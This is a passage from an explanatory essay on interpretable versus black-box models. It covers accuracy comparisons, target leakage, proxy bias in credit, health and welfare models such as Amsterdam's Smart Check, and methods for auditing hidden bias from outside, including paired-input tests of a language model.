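The researchers had decided in advance to ignore differences of less than 0.005, and by that standard the EBM was no worse than any of the other models. When they applied the models unchanged to 430,755 people surveyed the following year, their accuracy was almost the same.

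TabPFN v2 and TabICL are foundation models trained in advance on many tables, so they can make predictions from a new table without further training. TabICL had the highest AUC without the two inputs, but it beat the EBM by only 0.001. It took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second. Both foundation models date from 2025 and this is a single dataset, so the result does not rule out an advantage for newer foundation models or on other tables.

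The results of studies like this also depend on which interpretable model the researchers choose. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They included no black boxes, so they could not measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. But when the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did best and plain linear models did poorly, so comparing a neural network with a linear model would exaggerate that loss. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other methods performed similarly.

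An EBM is also harder to read than three rules, because with 37 inputs it can have 37 curves, plus terms for pairs of inputs. It may not be possible to get both the accuracy of an EBM and the clarity of a list that fits on a card.

### Answers hidden among the inputs

The two suspect inputs in the heart study were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan. Doctors may make that diagnosis or order the scan because a patient has had a heart attack, so the inputs partly reveal the answer, a fault called target leakage. A bank would have the same problem if its old loan files included the number of calls from the debt-collection department. A model could use the calls to identify past defaulters almost perfectly, but it would be much less useful for new applicants, who have not had any calls.

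Removing the two inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models once they were removed. According to Bin Tareaf and colleagues, dozens of published studies using such surveys report AUCs near 0.89, which their own models reached only with the leaking inputs. Some leakage may remain, because the survey asked whether people had ever had a heart attack, and inputs such as general health could partly result from one.

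The EBM relied on the leak as much as the black boxes did, so interpretability does not prevent this fault, but it does make it easier to spot. A cardiologist who saw a large contribution from chest scans would probably ask when the scans took place.

### Tables on which simple models do worse

Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes on tabular data. In the study of hospital falls, the old checklist had an AUC of 0.86, the version with new points reached 0.91, and XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees, reached 0.94. The researchers constrained the new points so that, for example, an older age group could never score lower than a younger one.

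The gap of 0.03 is hard to interpret because the labels mostly record nurses' care. XGBoost may be better at identifying patients in danger, or just better at predicting the nurses' decisions. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues varied how much preventive care a patient needed to count as high-risk. No item's share of the points changed by more than 2.9 percentage points, while one input's share of XGBoost's SHAP values changed by 24 percentage points. These are different measures of importance, but the points system seems to depend less on an arbitrary choice of label.

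The losses can be much larger. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared models on seven tables using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms. They also tested XNNTab, their own neural network, which makes its predictions from features that they then describe with short rules. These are the results for four of the tables:

| Task | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | XNNTab |
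|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

On credit risk, logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost, as Rudin would expect. On gestures and forest cover, the familiar interpretable models were far behind. Chance probably has less effect on which trees grow on a plot of land than on whether a borrower will lose a job, so these gaps also fit her account of noise. But they show that a simple model won't always do well on data in a table with meaningful columns. The comparison did not include an EBM, which might have narrowed the gaps.

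XNNTab nearly closed the gap on gestures, but people could probably not follow it. On forest cover, each prediction used an average of 115 active features. The researchers found the rules that describe the features after training, and could not find a rule for every feature, so part of the account is itself a post hoc explanation.

### Images and text

The claim of equal accuracy is weakest for images and text. Rudin acknowledges that very complex neural networks dominate both areas, and she limits her mathematical argument to problems with noisy outcomes. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so models can keep improving until they make almost no mistakes. Even a short rule about single pixels would also be useless.

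For images, Rudin proposes a different kind of interpretability, modelled on how a birdwatcher explains an identification. Her colleagues added a layer to a neural network that stores parts of training images as examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble the stored examples, then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. People can look at the matching parts, and these matches are steps in the actual calculation. The modified networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from.

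Inspecting the examples a network has stored would help people find some shortcuts. If a network for detecting pneumonia had stored the metal token in the corner of an X-ray as an example of the disease, a radiologist would notice. But ordinary network layers, which nobody can interpret, still determine what counts as similar. Two patches of lung might match because of the disease or because the same scanner produced them.

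Chest X-rays also don't clearly belong to either category in Rudin's division between noisy and noiseless problems. The diagnosis can be uncertain, which favours simple models, but the input consists of pixels, which favours neural networks. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) divide problems by type of data instead. They say neural networks are currently the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text, while most modern methods are about equally accurate on tabular data.

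There is no equally simple remedy for text. When an employer uses a language model to judge CVs, a model simple enough to fit on a card is unlikely to be able to replace it. The employer could first turn each CV into a table of qualifications and years of experience and then apply a points system, but this would lose some information, and the program that filled in the table could be biased too.

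### Why companies prefer secrecy

According to Rudin, courts still pay for COMPAS, even if a simple, free model works as well, because nobody has a clear way to profit from the simple model. A company can charge for each score from a secret formula, but a court that has read the simple model's three rules can apply them for free.

Courts have sometimes protected this business model. Garrett and Rudin describe a Pennsylvania case in which the defence wanted independent scientists to review a program that had analysed DNA evidence. The appeal court refused, saying "it would not be possible to market" the program if it were available for free.

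Profit explains why companies keep formulas secret better than it explains why they make them complicated. People inside Fair Isaac could read Hoadley's scorecards, but refused applicants could not. Replacing a neural network with a points system would not help applicants if the lender kept the points secret.

### Two proposed mandates

Because she doubts that the market will solve this, Rudin suggests two laws. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performed equally well. Selling a black box in those circumstances could count as false advertising. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are, so that others could judge whether the difference in accuracy justified using the black box.

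Rudin thinks the stronger law could end the sale of secret models for predicting reoffending, and possibly for credit scoring. She warns that if governments applied it too broadly, companies might stop developing useful models. Garrett and Rudin propose a related rule for criminal cases that would require the government to justify any use of AI that lawyers, judges and jurors could not fully understand.

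Both laws Rudin proposes depend on how regulators define equal performance. If they allowed a margin of 0.005, the EBM would disqualify every black box in the heart study. In the falls study, a hospital could keep XGBoost because its AUC was 0.03 higher, even though the labels did not measure falls.

If the training labels are biased, the stronger law could even favor the more biased model. Suppose a bank trains models on the decisions of loan officers who were prejudiced in a complicated way. A neural network might copy their prejudice more exactly than a short list of rules could, and so score higher on the bank's records. The bank could then use that score to claim an exemption. A regulator would have to examine the labels before comparing the models.

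Under the weaker law, the organisation that wants to keep its black box would run the comparison itself, so it could train the interpretable model carelessly and report a poor result. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this, but outsiders could check the result only if they had the data.

### Effort, trade secrets and gaming

Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work. Constraints make the search for a model harder, someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as interpretable, and many organisations lack suitably trained staff. She replies that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. That is true for society as a whole, but the bank pays the analysts while applicants suffer most from wrongful refusals, so the bank may still choose the cheaper option.

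Computing time is less of an obstacle. Billa and colleagues found that a method that looks for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the ordinary one, but produced smaller trees with similar accuracy. They allowed each method at most five minutes for the final training, and a bank could easily spare that much time.

A ban on secret models might also mean that nobody invests in new ones. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model, and expects universities and charities to be interested in work for the public good. This seems realistic for a reoffending score built from public records, but less so for a model that depends on expensive private data. Rudin acknowledges that BreezoMeter might never have developed its air-quality model if it had been required to publish it.

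Some companies argue that people would game a published formula. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measured creditworthiness properly, anyone who raised their score would have become a better borrower. This holds for inputs such as unpaid debts, since paying them off makes a default less likely, but not for inputs that are only correlated with repayment. If holders of a certain store card defaulted less often, applicants could get the card to raise their scores without becoming more reliable. Rudin herself points out that the inputs of a useful predictive model need not cause the outcome, so her reply does not cover all the models she defends. Age and past convictions are hard to fake, though, so gaming is a poor reason to keep a score that predicts reoffending secret.

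Companies could also keep the formula secret and give each applicant a counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan with \$5,000 less debt". Rudin objects that the company does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant. One person might find it easier to pay off the debt, and another to find a job that pays \$500 more a week. An applicant who could read the model could work this out for herself.

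### Medicine and treatments that nobody understood

Garrett and Rudin quote legal scholars who argue that AI in health care, like aspirin, may be trustworthy without anyone understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered its mechanism in 1971. Garrett and Rudin reply that these scholars have overlooked models that people can understand. That is a good answer where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, but it doesn't help with many problems involving images.

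Philosophers have worked out a more careful version of the objection. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that people are justified in believing a model's results if the process that produces them is usually right. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) applies this idea to telescope images and sets out when astronomers should trust a method they can't follow. The training data must cover a wide range of possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases their choices introduce. They must also test the method on objects they have already studied by other means. Beyond those objects, they should trust its results only if independent methods agree. Where such checks are available, Doboszewski and Elder see little need for interpretable models.

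Medicine has a check of this kind for drugs in the randomised trial, where researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, then see who recovers. Laboratory results also gave Obermeyer and colleagues an independent check, which helped them find the health algorithm's bias. They did not need to read the formula to find it, which supports the objection.

Lenders are usually in a worse position because of selective labels. For the kinds of applicants a bank has always refused, Doboszewski and Elder's conditions would require independent evidence, such as the results of lending to some of them at random. Without it, the bank has no record of reliable predictions about these people with which to defend a black box.

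## Whether an interpretable model makes bias visible

Rudin's claim that people can find faults more easily in an interpretable model matters most when bias is hidden. An accurate, interpretable model offers little protection against bias if its readers don't notice what is wrong with it.

### The asthma rule

The best-known evidence that an interpretable model makes bias visible comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Its most accurate model was a neural network, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program learned readable rules, including the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower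 risk of dying from pneumonia.

The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern linking it to fewer pneumonia deaths was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthma patients probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner. The hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without treatment, which they couldn't learn from a label that recorded who died after it. If they had relied on a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, they might have sent asthma patients home.

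The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it for asthma, but not what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. So they chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

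Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model of the same kind as the EBM to data on 14,199 of the patients. Its AUC was 0.86, slightly better than those of logistic regression and two black boxes. People could view each of the model's 56 terms as a graph. The asthma graph showed the old pattern, and two others showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s. The researchers again suspected that early and aggressive treatment was the cause, but had not confirmed it.

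Correcting such a term is easy, but choosing the right value for it is not. The model converts a patient's total points into a risk with the same formula as the scoring systems Rudin favours. About 10.9 percent of the patients died, which corresponds to a total of −2.1. Suppose that asthma contributes −0.4 points and a patient is otherwise average:

| Asthma term | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
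| −0.4, as learned | 7.6% |
| 0, after removing the term | 10.9% |
| +0.4, after reversing it | 15.4% |

The doctors' knowledge supports a positive value, but the records can't show how large it should be, because they contain so few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a fault that an ordinary accuracy test would miss, since the patients in the test set had received the same treatment. But this fault was easy to recognise because it had its own term and contradicted what most people believe about asthma. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. They could not discuss them all, so they looked at the most important terms for three patients.

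A reader also has to know what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer could reasonably keep the asthma term, because the insurer wants to predict how many patients will survive with the care they normally get.

### Rules that look sensible

None of the rules in the three-rule model for predicting arrests looks as odd as the asthma rule. One predicts another arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, which seems reasonable. But suppose two men have each committed ten offences. The first has two arrests on file, and the second has four because police patrol his neighbourhood more heavily. If the model counts arrests as prior offences, it predicts another arrest only for the second man. A reader can see exactly how the model reached both predictions, but can't tell from its rules that the second man has more arrests because of heavier patrols.

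Labels can have a similar fault. Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness* gives the example of a label based on days spent in jail, which would reflect known sentencing differences between Black and White defendants. A readable model that predicts this label might add points for a violent offence or a previous conviction, and no single line of the model would look wrong.

Bias can also go unnoticed in an interpretable model trained on a proxy label such as medical cost. Its terms might show that kidney failure and diabetes raise a patient's score, as a doctor would expect. The bias comes from hospitals spending less on some patients with these conditions, and a doctor reading the model has no reason to suspect that it gives those patients too few points.

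A readable rule can do harm for years. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple set of rules used from 2012 to 2023 to profile Dutch students who received a grant for living away from their parents. The rules contributed to indirect discrimination.

### What disappears with a protected attribute

If the cost model had included race, a reader might have seen the problem, because the graph for race would probably have shown lower costs for Black patients than for other patients with the same illnesses. *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2019) summarises a 2017 talk in which Caruana warned against deleting such attributes. Deleting them before training makes it harder to tell whether a model is still biased and to correct it.

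The earlier example of prejudiced loan officers shows why. They were 10 percentage points more likely to refuse minority applicants, who were far more common in district A than in district B. A simple additive model trained on their decisions would learn these terms:

| Term | Trained with ethnicity | Trained without ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the minority | +0.10 | Not in the model |
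| Lives in A rather than B | 0 | +0.07 |

Anyone can see the prejudice in the first version, but the second shows a modest effect of district, which could just as well reflect local unemployment. With more inputs, each would carry a smaller share of the penalty. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) argue that the main benefit of leaving out race or gender is that an organisation can then wrongly claim that its model is unbiased.

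Caruana recommends keeping the attribute during training and then removing what the model learned from it. In the example, the bank would set the first term to zero, and applicants with the same finances would get the same score in both districts. In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018) call a similar method "train then mask" and report that it improved fairness on several real datasets with very little loss of accuracy.

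The correction is simple here because the officers added the same penalty for every minority applicant. If they had instead required only minority applicants to have spent ten years with one employer, the prejudice would appear in a term combining ethnicity and employment, and the bank would have to find and remove that term as well. The method also does not correct inputs that are themselves biased, such as arrest records.

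The law is also an obstacle. American lenders usually may not ask about race. Matthews reports that Caruana is concerned that Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers data revealing ethnic origin, might make his approach harder in Europe.

Experiments confirm that deleting a sensitive attribute from the data is an unreliable way to make decisions fairer. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), removing gender from a dataset used to predict incomes barely changed either the disparity between men and women or the accuracy of the predictions. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, found that predictions of rearrest still differed by race after they left race out. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), deletion somewhat reduced the disparities in two of four policy problems,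 school crowdfunding and student outcomes. It had no effect on predictions about housing safety, and it made predictions about prisoners' mental health slightly less fair on average.

Deleting a feature such as sex can also make a model less accurate for the people the deletion is meant to protect. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, removed sex from an explainable boosting machine (EBM) that predicted income. The model's error measure rose by 5.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men.

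### Two readable models, two stories about race

Even when race stays in the data, a reader's conclusion may depend on how the developer trained the model. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on the Florida records that ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS. The models were about equally accurate, but one model's graph suggested that race made no difference to the risk of rearrest, while another's suggested that it made a large difference.

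This is partly because the methods differ in how many inputs they use. An ordinary EBM takes the inputs in turn, so each can contribute. Chang and colleagues compared it with a version that always picks the most useful input next. If criminal history carries much of the same information as race, this version may make little or no use of race, and its graph for race stays nearly flat. The racial pattern can still affect its predictions through the other inputs.

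A flat or missing term for race is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, which is a problem for Rudin's preference for models with few terms. Chang and colleagues prefer models that spread the credit over more inputs, because these give people more to investigate. They acknowledge that there is no easy way to judge which graph is closer to the true causes.

The training method also affects whether people can spot errors in the data. In intensive care records, Chang and colleagues noticed a sudden drop in the risk of death where a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen was exactly 332. Staff usually did not take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM's graph showed the drop, but a model restricted to smooth curves could not represent it and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values.

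### People who could see the model's workings

Caruana and his colleagues were specialists looking for faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested whether ordinary users notice a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

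The simplest formula had two inputs, adding \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot. To make the model produce a large error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added \$700,000 to the model's prediction, far more than they would be worth to a buyer.

People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people who saw a formula from the odd apartment.

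The other two experiments support this explanation. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake, but when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't.

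These results are good evidence that seeing a formula doesn't automatically help people catch errors, but they are weaker evidence about bias, because the participants were lay people judging one apartment at a time and the mistake concerned a rare case rather than a group. The researchers themselves could easily see from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, which let them design the trick apartment, and they remark that this would have been harder with a black box. It therefore seems better to have someone examine a model before a bank uses it than to expect a loan officer to find its faults while handling applications.

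More recent work also suggests that what people see of a model matters. In the 2026 bar exam study by Correll and colleagues, extra details about a discriminatory model made people agree with it more. Those details were charts and accuracy figures, not the rule itself, which used only race and gender. People would probably have objected at once if they had been able to read the rule.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

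Amsterdam tried to build a fair, interpretable model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, which can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describe the model, Smart Check. It was an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy variables such as postcodes.

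The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on recent applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged. These are the results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
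| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. Both can be true because the figures imply that staff judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in this data worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It also found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

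The city found the model's nationality bias by comparing its decisions with nationality data that the model did not use. Nobody could have seen the bias by inspecting the model alone, because it had no graph for nationality. A reader would also have had to know how assets, addresses and the other inputs differed between nationalities.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western nationality. For the other applicants, they did the reverse. On the test data, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, were now at an even greater disadvantage, which the city had not checked for.

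In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold for flagging applicants was too low. More than half the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A low threshold could explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias changed direction.

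Chance may have contributed to the gap. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women. Even if its long-run error rate were the same for both, a gap at least that large would appear in about 8 percent of such pilots. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

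The city went back to its caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

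Openness helped in Amsterdam, although the evidence of bias came from counting decisions. A council of welfare recipients and advocates reviewed the plans and persuaded the city to drop some inputs, and journalists could see how the model would score an imaginary applicant.

### Matching faults to the facts that expose them

Reading works best when a fault has its own term and conflicts with something the reader already knows. The further a fault lies from the formula, the more the reader depends on facts from elsewhere:

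| Fault | What a reader sees in the model | Facts needed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the predicted risk | A term that contradicts medical knowledge | How hospitals treated these patients |
| An input reveals the answer, such as calls from debt collectors | A surprisingly large term | When the bank recorded the input |
| District stands in for ethnicity | A term for district | Who lives in each district |
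| Police record some people's offences more often | A sensible rule about arrests | Where police patrol, or surveys of offending |
| Cost stands in for illness | Sensible terms for each disease | Measurements of patients' health |
| One group suffers more wrong decisions | Often nothing unusual | Each person's group and the correct decision |

In the first three rows, an interpretable model gives an investigator a specific question to ask, which a black box might not. In the last three, the investigator has to suspect the problem before looking for it, and needs much the same evidence for either kind of model.

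## Testing a model for hidden bias from outside

An investigator can gather much of the evidence of bias without reading the model, by running cases through it and comparing the results. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that this could make discrimination easier to prove than when people make the decisions. A manager accused of turning down women may lie, or may not know why he chose as he did. With a model, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant, run the application again and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also check what data the developers used and what outcome they trained the model to predict.

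These checks help to trace a gap to its cause, which nobody can do in the same way for a manager's judgement. If a firm's model rejects more women than men, the cause may be the rule it learned, the outcome its developers chose for it to predict or the inputs they gave it. Or the men and women who applied may differ on average, for example because some of them went to worse schools.

People's decisions can also be tested for bias from outside. Economists have sent employers invented CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with White-sounding names got about 50 percent more callbacks. But a manager would notice the same CV under two names, so these experiments are better evidence about employers in general than about a single decision.

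The argument also depends on laws that Kleinberg and colleagues want, which would make developers store the training data and every part of the model, and let investigators experiment with them. Without such laws, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

### Counting errors group by group

Subgroup testing means measuring a model's errors separately for each group of people. The tester needs the model's output, the correct answer and the person's group for every case, but does not need to know how the model works.

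British police forces use a face-recognition system to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the system for the Home Office. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the false-match rate was 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for White people. A tester can easily see a gap that large without knowing anything about the network.

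Measuring the bias did not stop it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias".

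### Groups too small to test

A finding of "no significant bias" can mean that a large test ruled out any gap worth worrying about, or that a small test could not have found one. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how large a group must be for a comparison of refusal rates to be useful. If a model refuses 90 percent of all applicants, the group must have at least 35 members, because 35 people whom the model treats like everyone else still have a chance of $0.9^{35}$, or about 2.5 percent, of all being refused. In a smaller group that chance is higher, so even a refusal rate of 100 percent would not be convincing evidence of discrimination. If the model refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten can be enough, but only if it refuses at least nine of them.

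Auditors often use the same fixed cut-off, such as a gap of 20 percentage points, whether a group has 10 people or 10,000. Ferrara and colleagues replace the cut-off with a test that adjusts to the size of the group.

Five attributes with four values each make 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 people has an average of fewer than ten people per combination. *meval* (2025) presents software for this kind of testing that lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. These limits make testing practical but leave the smallest groups unchecked.

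*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. If one group's approval rate is 12 points too low, with a plausible range of 3 to 21, the score is 3. If another group's rate is 25 points too low but the plausible range includes zero, the score is 0, which means the gap is unresolved, not that the model is fair. The overall score averages across groups, so a model can get a good score partly because many groups are too small to test.

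*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people can misread such a result. The researchers invented 1,000 patient records with a built-in difference between men and women, then trained two models to predict who would return to hospital. The share of returning patients that a logistic regression correctly identified differed by 25.6 percentage points between the sexes. For a random forest, a black box made of many decision trees, the gap was 5.5 points and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that their audit can distinguish systematic discrimination from random variation. But both models learned from the same biased data, so the smaller gap may well be real, and 1,000 patients may be too few to confirm it.

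### Checking the label as well

Subgroup testing also relies on correct labels, so it would have missed the bias in the health algorithm, which predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) present a method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that might have revealed this bias. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct each group's records, and estimate how many records it would need to do this well. If that number differs a lot between Black and White patients with the same label, the label may apply to different kinds of patients in each group.

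The researchers tried this on 1,024 patients from the health algorithm's data. Among patients labelled high-risk because of their total cost, one racial group needed about 39 percent more records than the other. When the researchers used the number of chronic conditions as the label, the difference was no longer significant. A difference like this is only a hint that a label is faulty, since two groups of patients can differ for many reasons. The test helps most when the hospital has recorded a better label to compare.

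### Imitating a secret score

Outsiders auditing a secret score such as COMPAS may have only old records of people's scores and later behavior. Tan and colleagues designed *Distill-and-Compare* for this situation. They train two interpretable models on the same people and inputs, one to imitate the secret score and the other to predict the actual outcome. Both models are additive, so an auditor can subtract each input's contribution in one from its contribution in the other.

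Suppose an auditor did this with a bank's secret score and found these terms:

| Input | Imitation of the bank's score | Model of actual defaults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Lives in district A | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.06 |

The bank seems to treat missed payments about right but to overestimate the risk of people in district A. The auditor did not have to suspect the district beforehand, which is an advantage over subgroup testing. The auditor can also include race in both models, even if the secret score does not use it. The race term in the imitation then shows whether people of different races with otherwise similar records get different scores.

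Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores they knew something about. One was a published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon, which gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The imitation recovered those points and gave none to the other inputs. For a Chicago police score, they supplied 16 inputs, and the imitation gave no weight to the eight that the police said they did not use.

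For COMPAS, the model imitating its scores and the model trained on recorded outcomes agreed about prior offences, and about age between 20 and 70. But the imitation gave Black defendants higher scores, and White defendants lower ones, than the recorded outcomes justified. It also overestimated women's risk compared with men's.

Because the additive model can fit a curve for age, these results are less open to Rudin's objection that ProPublica handled age too crudely. However, the model imitated COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of about 2 points on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10. A more complicated model did no better. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

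The likely cause was missing inputs. If a secret score uses informative data that the auditor lacks, such as a person's work history, the imitation and the outcome model will tend to make errors about the same people. The errors of the two COMPAS models were weakly but clearly correlated, at 0.10 to 0.13, while those for the other three scores the researchers studied had correlations close to zero. The race term may therefore reflect missing answers that differ between Black and White defendants. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the outcome model overstates their risk too, so the comparison understates the unfairness.

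Brendan O'Connor, a computer scientist who was not involved, said that such approximations are reasonable if a company will not reveal how its system works (Gallagher, 2017, *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias*). They do seem reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but the COMPAS results could not prove that the formula uses race.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

An auditor who can submit cases to the model does not need to imitate it. A paired-input test gives the model two inputs that differ in one attribute and compares its decisions. The auditor does not need to know anyone's real ethnicity or the correct answer for each case, because the auditor creates the difference between the inputs.

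Suppose a bank uses a language model to judge written loan applications, and an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether they include a particular attribute. In 945 pairs, both versions get the same decision. In 40, only the version with the attribute gets the loan, and in 15, only the version without it does. The attribute therefore raises the approval rate by 25 in 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points.

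Some of these 55 flips may be accidents, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can give the same application two different answers. But accidents should go in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

$$\frac{(40-15)^2}{40+15}=\frac{625}{55}\approx 11.4$$

If the attribute made no difference, the probability of a value this large would be about 0.0008. The calculation excludes the other 945 pairs because they give no information about the direction of an effect.

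An auditor who tests many attributes needs a stricter threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.05, testing 50 harmless attributes would produce 2.5 false alarms on average. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of attributes, which gives 0.001. The p-value from McNemar's formula is still just below this threshold, but an exact calculation, which avoids the formula's approximation, gives 0.00102, just above it.

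Pairing makes it much easier to detect small effects. With these 1,000 pairs, the plausible range for the effect is about 1.1 to 3.9 points. If the auditor had sent the two versions to the bank as 2,000 unrelated applications, and the bank had approved about half, the range would have been about −1.9 to 6.9 points, which includes zero.

### Letting a language model propose the attributes

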